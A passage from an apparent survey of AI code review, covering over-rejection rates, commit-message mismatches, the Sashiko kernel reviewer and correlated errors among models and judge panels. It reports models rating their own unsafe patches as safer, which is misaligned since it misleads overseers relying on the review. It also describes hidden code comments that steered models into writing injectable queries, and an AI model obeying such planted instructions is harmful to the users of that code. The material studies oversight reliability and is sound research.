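| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% | 26.2% | 99.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% | 25.6% | 94.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% | 35.9% | 95.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 57.3% | 93.9% | 84.1% |

The catch rates are far higher than the detection rates in CR-Bench-v2, surely in part because the programs are short and the model sees all of the code. The scoring is also more generous. A model gets credit for rejecting a faulty program even if it gives the wrong reason, whereas a comment in CR-Bench-v2 has to identify the actual bug. A model that rejects 73% of correct programs would reject most faulty ones even if it understood none of them.

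Asking for more detail made over-rejection worse. When GPT-4o was asked for an explanation and a repair, it accepted no faulty HumanEval programs, but it rejected 120 correct ones instead of 43. On MBPP, its over-rejection rate reached 87.9%. Asking for a fix may bias the model toward finding a fault. However, Mistral's model became more lenient on HumanEval when asked only for an explanation.

In a real project, where most changes are acceptable, these error rates would produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 5% of 1,000 programs are defective and the reviewer performs like Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the simplest prompt. It rejects about 49 of the 50 defective programs and 249 of the 950 good ones, so only about 16% of its rejections are correct. A team that had to investigate every rejection would probably start approving the rejected programs without checking them.

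Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In nearly half (48.2%), the model alleged a logic error, often without an example that anyone could check. The model made up a requirement in another 14.1%, imagined a boundary error in 13.2% (such as "less than" where the code should have "less than or equal to"), and misread the requirement in 11.7%. The models rarely complained about style.

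A reviewer model that has to infer unwritten invariants will invent some of them. Writing the invariants down removes the need to guess, but the model may still report a violation that doesn't exist. It helps to ask the model for a specific sequence of events that breaks the invariant, such as a scanner's cable failing just before a person walks up to a robot arm. An engineer can trace that sequence through the code in a few minutes, which isn't possible with a general remark that the sensor logic looks unsafe.

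The models in this study are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so the exact rates are weak evidence about current reviewers. Some of the "wrong" rejections may also be defensible. Many MBPP requirements are a single sentence, and a careful reader could worry about a case that the sentence leaves open. That might be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs but only 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs.

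### Checking a description against its patch

To catch an overclaim, the reviewer has to compare the code with what its author wrote about it. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) tested this on commit messages, the short descriptions developers attach to each saved change. A false message can hide harmful code. In 2018, someone added a dependency with a hidden backdoor to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, under a message describing a routine update. The backdoor stole the keys to Bitcoin wallets and went unnoticed for months.

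Zhang and colleagues had a language model falsify accurate messages, each in one of seven ways. It could change the name of a function, a file or a component, swap the operation (for example, "remove" for "add"), change the stated purpose, leave out significant changes, or add a feature. After checking that the false messages were false and the accurate ones accurate, they showed six open-weight models each message with its patch and asked whether the two agreed.

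On average, the models flagged 85.95% of the false messages, but they also flagged 36.2% of the accurate ones. As with requirements, false alarms become a problem when most of the material is sound. Gong and colleagues found clear mismatches between description and code in 1.7% of agents' pull requests. If a reviewer with these average rates read 1,000 such pull requests, it would flag about 15 of the 17 false descriptions and 356 of the accurate ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be right. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the false alarms but made them miss more of the false messages.

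The models were good at spotting false claims about components, file paths and operations, which they could check almost word for word against the patch. They were worst at spotting false claims about purpose, because checking those requires understanding what the code achieves.

"All motor commands are now limited" would be hard to check for a different reason, which is that the evidence against it is outside the patch. None of the seven alterations covers this kind of error, where a claim that is true in some cases is made about all of them. Zhang and colleagues tried adding 20 lines of code from around each change, which helped the larger models and confused the smaller ones, but those lines wouldn't include the recovery routine, which is not near the change. "Fully tested" is easier to check because the tests are in the patch.

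### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

The best evidence for reading-only review comes from Linux. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced the Sashiko review system on the kernel developers' mailing list in March. Gushchin and colleagues at Google had tested it on 1,000 recent bugs, without filtering out the hard ones. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of them. Kernel developers who fix a bug usually add a "Fixes:" tag naming the commit that introduced it. The tag is better evidence of a bug's origin than `git blame` because it comes from a person who understood the problem.

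Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, so the test shows that a model could have caught about half of the bugs that got past them. That is useful for a team that already has human reviewers. Sashiko's documentation also cites the result as a sign that the system is in some sense already above human level, but this comparison is unfair to the humans. Any bug that a human reviewer caught never entered the kernel, so it could not be among the 1,000, and the test can't show how many of those bugs Sashiko would have missed.

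The rate was in the low 30s a couple of months earlier. Gushchin credits the improvement to better models, a better sequence of review steps and better instructions for particular parts of the kernel. The one-third rate that the best systems reached in CR-Bench-v2 is therefore not an upper limit. Gushchin doubts that reviewers can find every bug by reading code, because some, such as obscure build failures and performance problems, are nearly impossible to see there. The announcement doesn't include the team's rule for deciding whether a comment matched a bug, and a lenient rule would raise the reported rate.

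An AI reviewer caught the kind of fault that matters in safety-critical code when it reviewed a Linux kernel patch. The patch, described in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), added hash algorithms to a set of cryptographic functions. Each type of algorithm in that set supplies a list of operations, including one that sets a secret key. Hashing needs no key, so the patch's author left that entry empty. But an older function, written when every type had a key, called the entry without checking that it existed, which would crash the kernel. The AI reviewer flagged the danger, and Wu and colleagues later triggered the crash with a small program.

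The patch was reasonable in itself, but other code relied on the unwritten invariant that every type has an operation for setting a key, and the patch broke it. The timeout handler in the robot-arm patch similarly breaks an unwritten assumption that `person_near` is up to date. A single case that the researchers chose as an illustration can't give a catch rate for such faults, but it shows that a model can catch them by reading code.

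False alarms are the main complaint. Gushchin found that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked, and its documentation puts false positives well within 20%, most of them debatable. Both judgements rest on limited manual checks by the people who built it. Outside figures are worse. Wu and colleagues cite an evaluation of 48 review threads in which 16 of the reviews were incorrect. They also report that only 21.2% of Sashiko's emails get a reply, and that maintainers, the developers responsible for parts of the kernel, confirmed just 9.3% of its findings when the report was text alone. The 9.3% figure doesn't measure precision, because a maintainer who never replies has neither confirmed nor rejected a finding.

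A reviewer's measured accuracy also depends on whether reviews or comments are counted. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) recounts a dispute between two kernel maintainers. Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of reviewing memory management changes, noting that about 60% of its reviews found actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this figure counted reviews, not comments. If each review contained five comments, and 60% of reviews contained one correct comment while the rest contained none, only 12% of all comments would be correct, and the maintainer would have to read every one.

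Developers who have used Sashiko disagree about whether it is worth the trouble. In *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a developer posting as pbonzini reported that it had found six things worth changing in one series of patches, including a few small bugs. pbonzini recommended it as a second opinion for developers submitting complex changes, but did not think its reports were ready for maintainers. Another participant replied that a false alarm from a tool is pure loss, whereas a human reviewer who raises one at least learns from the reply. They also recalled advice from the makers of Coverity, an older bug-finding tool, that a false positive rate above 30% is definitely bad and the target should be below 20%. Sashiko's builders estimate that its rate is within that target, but the outside count was 16 in 48, or 33%.

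In May, Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained of useless noise from the Sashiko bot and objected to it issuing a formal statement that only a human reviewer may make. But Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, compared Sashiko to a testing bot that Intel had run for years, which developers welcomed because its reports were useful and its noise was low. Tso added that the ext4 file system's developers had decided to treat Sashiko the same way. The Linux kernel project as a whole has moved toward more AI review. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the tools in July (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). By October, according to Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, developers were running several frontier models on each patch to filter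 out invented findings.

### Finding bugs and certifying a change

Recent reports describe AI finding large numbers of bugs. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a steep rise in the number of catalogued vulnerabilities in the kernel. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot project in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. These are real achievements, but they don't make the detection rates above out of date, because an auditor needs to know what share of bugs a reviewer misses, and counts of bugs found don't measure that.

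A bug hunter succeeds by finding some bugs. It can search a whole codebase, focus on the places that look promising, and discard whatever it can't confirm. If it reports 99 real bugs and misses 900 others, the projects are still better off. Developers can check each report because it names a place in the code. An auditor that certifies a change, however, is responsible for the bugs that nobody reported. It can't choose an easier change to review, and a single missed bug makes the certificate wrong.

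A review that finds no defects is weak evidence for such a certificate. Suppose again that 5% of changes are defective. If the reviewer catches 53% of defects and never raises a false alarm, 2.4% of the changes it passes are still defective. If it catches a third, 3.4% are. Either improvement may be very useful for a website. But for a team that needs to know whether this change disconnects the dose limit, the review has reduced the chance of a defect by only about half, or less.

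An auditor can get more from a reviewer by asking it to list what it checked, such as each motor command and the path it takes to the limiter. The auditor can then compare that list with the results of a simple text search of the code. If the reviewer only returns an empty list of bugs, the auditor can't check its work this way.

Whether running the same reviewer again helps depends on whether it misses the same bugs each time. According to Sashiko's documentation, the tool can find a bug on one run and miss it on the next, given the same input. If every bug had a 53% chance of detection on each run, independent of the others, three runs would catch about 90% of them. But if the reviewer always misses the same bugs, more runs won't find them.

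## Why different models make the same mistakes

A team worried about defects its AI reviewer misses can add a second reviewer that runs on another company's model. The benefit depends on how often the two miss the same defects. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which models write programs or answer questions, and from theory that engineers developed in the 1980s for software written by people.

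### The cost of correlated errors

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of defects. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. To allow for correlated errors, write a 1 for each defect that a reviewer misses and a 0 for each one it catches, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two reviewers' lists. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same defects. If each reviewer has the miss rate $m$, the definition of correlation is

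$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

Rearranging it gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With a correlation of 0.4, both reviewers miss 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 17.4% of defects, nearly twice the 9% that independence predicts.

The second reviewer also misses 58% (17.4/30) of the defects that the first one missed, compared with only 30% of defects in general.

### Why hard cases are enough

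Reviewers that have nothing in common can still make correlated errors if some cases are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proves this for programs written by separate teams, and the argument also applies to reviewers.

Suppose 80% of defects are easy, and any reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each one. The other 20% are hard, and any reviewer has a 90% chance of missing each of those. On any particular defect, one reviewer's result has no influence on another's. Each reviewer misses 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of defects, so we might expect two of them to miss 0.26², or 6.8%. In fact, both miss

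$$0.8 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.9^2 = 17\%$$

Nearly all of these joint misses are hard defects. In general, if $\theta$ is the chance that a reviewer misses a given defect, and $\bar\theta$ is its average over all defects, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar\theta^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is zero only if every defect is equally hard to find, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

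How hard a defect is to find depends on which reviewers are available and what they can see. Every current model may struggle with a defect that an engineer would find easily. Ten reviewers that see only the robot-arm patch would all miss the recovery routine, whichever models they run on.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Applied to two reviewers, A and B, each defect now has two difficulties, and the variance becomes a covariance:

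$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar\theta_A\bar\theta_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Suppose A and B still miss 26% of defects each, but find different defects hard. Each misses 10% of the defects it finds easy and 90% of those it finds hard. If 60% of defects are easy for both, 20% are hard only for A and 20% are hard only for B, then the share missed by both is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.2%. This is lower than the 6.8% expected if their misses were independent.

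Deliberately combining different review methods therefore helps when different problems are hard for each method. A text search for every statement that commands the motor would find the recovery routine immediately, but it can't reveal that a timeout leaves an old sensor reading in place. A model that reads the patch can catch the old reading but could easily miss the recovery routine. The same problems might be hard for two models from different companies, in which case choosing the second model from a different company adds very little.

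### An experiment from 1986, repeated with coding agents

Engineers developed this theory for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority decides the output. It works well if the programs rarely fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. If the failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With the spread of difficulty they assumed across inputs, reaching that rate would take 17 programs.

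Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The decision depends on 15 conditions, many of them geometrical. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

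Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification. They used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, drawn from five agent systems (including Claude Code and Codex), 23 models and three languages. Each combination had one attempt at the program.

| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
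|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115.36 |

In both experiments, the programs failed together far more often than chance predicts, about ten times as often for the students' programs and nearly four times as often for the agents'. The agents' lower ratio doesn't mean that they were more independent, because the expected number of joint failures depends heavily on which programs are in the pool. Among the agents' 13 Pascal programs alone, Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures against an expected 2.7.

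Programs still failed on the same inputs when they came from different universities or different companies. In 1986, two of the inputs each made eight programs fail, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities. In 2026, there were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

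The agents' most common shared mistake was geometric. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a line, the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't. The code looks reasonable and gives the right answer for triangles without an obtuse angle.

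Four of the students' programs shared the fault of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Some programs overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. By contrast, the faults that Knight and Leveson describe as uncorrelated were slips, such as using the wrong array index. They suggest that compilers and tests may remove the slips and leave the shared misconceptions behind. If so, the defects that remain after an author model has tested its own code are the ones a similar reviewer is most likely to miss.

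Ron and colleagues also simulated a vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They present this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

Voting helped, but much of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program. That program, one of 48, failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting removed individual errors but did very little about shared ones. If all the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, a group of three would have failed only about 0.3 times on average. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, because at least two of their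 three programs had the same fault.

### More problems, same result

Both versions of the experiment use one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested much more broadly, with twelve models, 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed the same tests. For example, two programs that fail 6 and 5 of 30 tests would share one failure on average if their failures were independent.

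The programs shared far more failures than they would have if they had failed independently. The excess was significant for 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Safety rules tend to break on edge cases, so the increase is worrying. It may be partly an artefact, since there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and more tests make the same correlation easier to detect.

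Nogueira and colleagues then compared the actual gain in reliability from voting with the gain they would expect if the programs failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that gain and groups of five achieved 44%. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for groups of five.

The choice of model mattered most. Groups of programs from a single model achieved only 27% of the possible gain with three programs and 24% with five. Mixing languages helped slightly, and mixing prompts hardly at all, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. A team that runs one model five times with five different prompts can therefore expect little extra protection. Mixing models has limits too, since the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS scored alone.

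Some of the apparent variety was also superficial, because programs can fail different tests through the same misunderstanding. In one problem, a program had to work out from the layout of a grid whether certain values were connected. The 34 partly correct programs that the researchers inspected failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring the layout.

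These models are mostly small or old by current standards, and contest problems are unlike control software. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems should make models' errors more independent, because the problems are short, self-contained and clearly specified. That seems right about the effect of ambiguity, but a large system also offers more ways to go wrong, which could make two models less likely to make the same mistake.

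### Models as judges

Studies in which models answer questions or judge answers are closer to review, because the model has to give a verdict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one 71-model leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

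Kim and colleagues then used several models as judges, each marking other models' answers correct when they matched its own. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted mistakes that they also made themselves. At about the same time, Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), devised a measure of model similarity that adjusts for accuracy. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves.

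Later measurements put a number on what a panel of judges is worth. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the effective number of judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally stable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, which would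 be reassuring for a single judge but is poor for nine supposedly separate opinions.

The newest models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two responses. Ten judgments from small open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among the study's six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40).

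The errors of frontier and open-weight models were only weakly correlated (0.07). Adding five open-weight judges to the six frontier ones roughly doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% without the other judges. Adding more independent judges doesn't necessarily improve a panel if the new ones are often wrong.

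*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a similar result from a different field. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

These studies score a panel by its majority vote. A code audit can use a stricter rule and investigate every objection. A weak reviewer that notices something unusual is therefore more useful in an audit than in a vote, provided someone can deal with the extra false alarms.

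### Where the shared mistakes come from

An ambiguous specification can lead careful authors to make the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions require a program to compare an angle with a threshold, and the program can measure the angle on either side. Both choices give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires a comparison function with limited precision, which can give different answers in borderline cases. Some of the agents' programs failed because they used the opposite side from the reference program. Adding reviewers won't fix this kind of error, but writing the rule more precisely will, which is another reason to state invariants explicitly.

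Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis gives only limited support for that. No sensible reading of a rule about whether points fit inside a circle calls for the circumcircle. Codex worked from the same specification, and none of its eleven programs that passed the entry tests failed in the million-input test. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

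Hard cases are a better explanation for the circle mistake. The 1986 experiment shows that programmers can make the same mistakes without shared training data, since the students had varied backgrounds and worked separately. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

Difficulty seems to explain less of the overlap among models that act as judges. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it. Grouping the items into three difficulty levels accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the models' errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the open-weight models' errors. Adjusting for it barely changed the frontier models' correlation on one of their two datasets and lowered it slightly on the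 other, which suggests that some questions are hard for strong models in particular.

Shared training is the obvious possible explanation. AI companies train on much of the same public text and code, then often use similar methods for further training. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agree more on wrong answers, which fits this explanation. But none of these experiments tests it directly by comparing models trained on separate data. Hossain and colleagues did train three small models further with one common method, which slightly reduced the correlation.

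Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors, because every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose three independent judges are each right 95% of the time, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Each judge would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and the faulty answers alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33 between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among the open-weight judges. But the effect is much larger for accurate judges, because faulty labels account for more of their apparent errors, so 0.56 may overstate how often the frontier models err together. A code benchmark has the same problem if its official tests are wrong.

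### From two authors to an author and a reviewer

When two models make the same mistakes writing code, that is only indirect evidence that one would miss those mistakes when reviewing the other's code. A model that would write the circumcircle mistake might still recognise it in someone else's code, particularly if the prompt asks it to try three points that lie almost in a line. Or it might accept the code because it would have written the same thing. Kim and colleagues' study doesn't show which is more likely, because its judges marked answers against their own and so had to accept any wrong answer that matched, whereas a code reviewer can reason about the program itself.

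There is still reason to expect trouble, because a reviewer sees only the defects that the author introduced and failed to notice, and those aren't a random sample. In the earlier example, 20% of possible defects are hard. If the author model misses easy and hard defects at the same rates as the reviewers, 69% of the defects in its finished patch are hard. A reviewer that misses 26% of defects in general would miss 65% of the defects in that patch. This calculation assumes that what is hard to get right when writing code is equally hard to notice when reading it. Only tests that pair particular authors with particular reviewers can show how far that is true.

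## Choosing and combining reviewers

When an author model finishes a patch, a team can ask it to check the work in the same conversation, open a fresh session of the same model, send the patch to a different model, or use a panel of several. Review in the same conversation costs least because the model has already read the files. The other options cost more, but their reviewers should, in theory, repeat fewer of the author's mistakes. A few experiments have tested specific pairs of author and reviewer models, and their results don't fit the theory neatly.

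### The author in the same session

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate work more favorably when the conversation presents it as their own. In the baseline, the patch was in the user's message in a new conversation. In another version, the same patch appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote a patch and rated it within one reply.

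The experiments covered ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one experiment, the researchers hid comments in the code that looked like a maintainer's instructions to do something unsafe, such as write a database query vulnerable to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instructions, then asked it how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. Models generally rated these patches as safer when the patches were presented as the model's own earlier work. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch.

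Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the work, and it often disappeared when the work came from another model. A team that tests self-review on old patches may therefore get good results, then find that the reviewer is more lenient with code it has just written.

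The conversations in this study were short, so it can't show how the bias changes after an agent has worked on a task for hours. Other research suggests that models aren't always defensive about their work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* tested four model families in 2026 and found no detectable difference between how the models that wrote the drafts and fresh models treated corrections that a program had verified as improvements. But the drafts weren't code, and accepting a good correction is easier than finding the fault.

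A model can also appear to prefer its own code because it prefers that code's style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code, and no model significantly preferred its own code once the researchers had made the styles uniform. A preference for documented code is a problem for safety reviews even when the reviewer didn't write the code, because a speed limiter can have good comments even if some motor commands bypass it.

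### The same model in a fresh session

Khullar and colleagues found that moving the work into a new conversation largely avoids the bias they measured, but the model may not find more defects as a result. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Reviewers listed the errors they found, and a program matched their lists against the planted errors.

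Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a single figure that is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude's average F1 as a reviewer was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work. The difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a fresh session, because only the reviewer in the original session could see the user's request.

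Song's earlier paper had reported a significant advantage for fresh sessions (p = 0.008), but that test used only the first of three runs, the only one in which fresh sessions scored best. While auditing the records, Song found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Nobody could confirm that these findings were unedited model output, so Song excluded the run, and the advantage of fresh sessions shrank. Other papers still cite the earlier result. For example, *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) uses it to support the design of a multi-agent review process.

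The revised result doesn't show that same-session review is safe. Song counted the errors that reviewers listed, whereas Khullar and colleagues measured ratings and approvals, and a model could list as many errors yet still be too willing to approve. The planted errors also came from separate sessions, so they were not mistakes that the author had made and overlooked, which is where Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias. A fresh session is still a sensible default because it takes little extra effort, but a team shouldn't expect it to find many more defects.

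Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation gave the lowest F1, 21.7%, and was the only condition significantly different from a fresh session. But self-critique helped every model in the experiment by Pereira and colleagues. The prompts may explain the difference. Pereira and colleagues asked for a revised list of all the problems, while Song asked Claude to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned. A model that followed Song's instruction would leave out errors it had already found, so its second list would score worse.

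### A different model

Song also had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review the work. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3%, but this was not significantly above the 28.6% Claude scored in a fresh session. The smallest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 24.0%. A single review by another company's model was therefore not clearly better than a fresh review by the model that wrote the work, and a weak reviewer may well be worse.

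One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two fresh Claude reviews. Both figures come from the most favourable combination of runs, but the ranges don't overlap. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

The mixed pair's gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material, rather than from the two reviewers being different. To check, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, excluding one piece of work on which a session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of the remaining 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, which is not a significant difference.

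In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors on its own and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Both missed the remaining 65. If their misses had been independent, we would expect both to miss about 54.

On the ten code modules, fresh Claude reviews had a higher F1 (40.7%) than GPT-5.4 (37.2%). GPT-5.4's overall advantage came from the tutorials. Changing the model barely helped with planted omissions of required functions, which are the closest thing in the experiment to a missing integration. Across all the material, Claude found 19% of these omissions and GPT-5.4 found 21%.

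The matching program makes all of these counts approximate. It could count a comment on the right line as correct even if the comment described the wrong problem. It also searched for Korean keywords, although 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings and exaggerated the benefit of a second model.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of author and reviewer for two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on GPT-5.5. It used 116 programming-contest problems of medium or high difficulty. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft program, could not run code, and had to return either the draft or a corrected version. Hidden tests then determined whether the returned program was correct.

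| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Using a different model as the reviewer helped when Claude reviewed Codex and did harm when Codex reviewed Claude. The obvious explanation is that Claude is better at these problems. Because the reviewer was stronger than the author in the first case and weaker in the second, the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of the reviewer's strength. A better test would pair models from different companies that solve about the same share of the problems, or use several reviewers of varying strength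 from each company.

Claude may not have needed to find the faults in Codex's drafts. As the reviewer, it returned a whole program, so it could have ignored the draft and solved the problem itself. Working alone, it passed on 91.4% of the problems, slightly more than the 89.7% it reached as a reviewer. At least one of its 26 fixes only removed formatting that had kept the testing system from reading the program.

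Codex fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong drafts but only three of Claude's ten. Ten drafts is a small sample, but this is what we would expect if a stronger author leaves mostly hard defects. Claude also fixed three of its own ten, so there is no sign here that a different company's model was better than Claude at finding Claude's mistakes.

The 13 correct programs that Codex broke show the risk of letting reviewers edit code. In one case, it replaced a working method for tracking a median with one that failed. A reviewer that only reports suspected defects wastes someone's time when it is wrong, but one that rewrites a working dose limit has produced new safety code that nobody has reviewed. Xiang and colleagues suggest prompting the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs any change.

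A small experiment by the blogger clementzach comes closer to separating the effect of a reviewer's strength from the effect of using a different model from the one that wrote the code. Two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each solved about 400 short Python problems and reviewed both sets of solutions. A regression estimated separate effects for the model that wrote the code, the model that reviewed it, and whether they were the same. The odds of detecting a bug were about a third lower when a model reviewed its own code. This is direct evidence that models have more trouble with bugs in their own code, even in a new review. However, using the same model for both roles made no measurable difference to how many programs were still wrong at the end, because reviews rarely turned a broken program into a working one.

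### Adding more reviewers

Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analyses reviews from one software team's daily work. Two to four models independently reviewed each piece of work, and a person then combined their reports into a list of confirmed defects. The 18 pieces analysed had 154 such defects. No model found more than 64% of those in the work it reviewed, and for 87 of the 154 (56.5%), only one model reported the defect.

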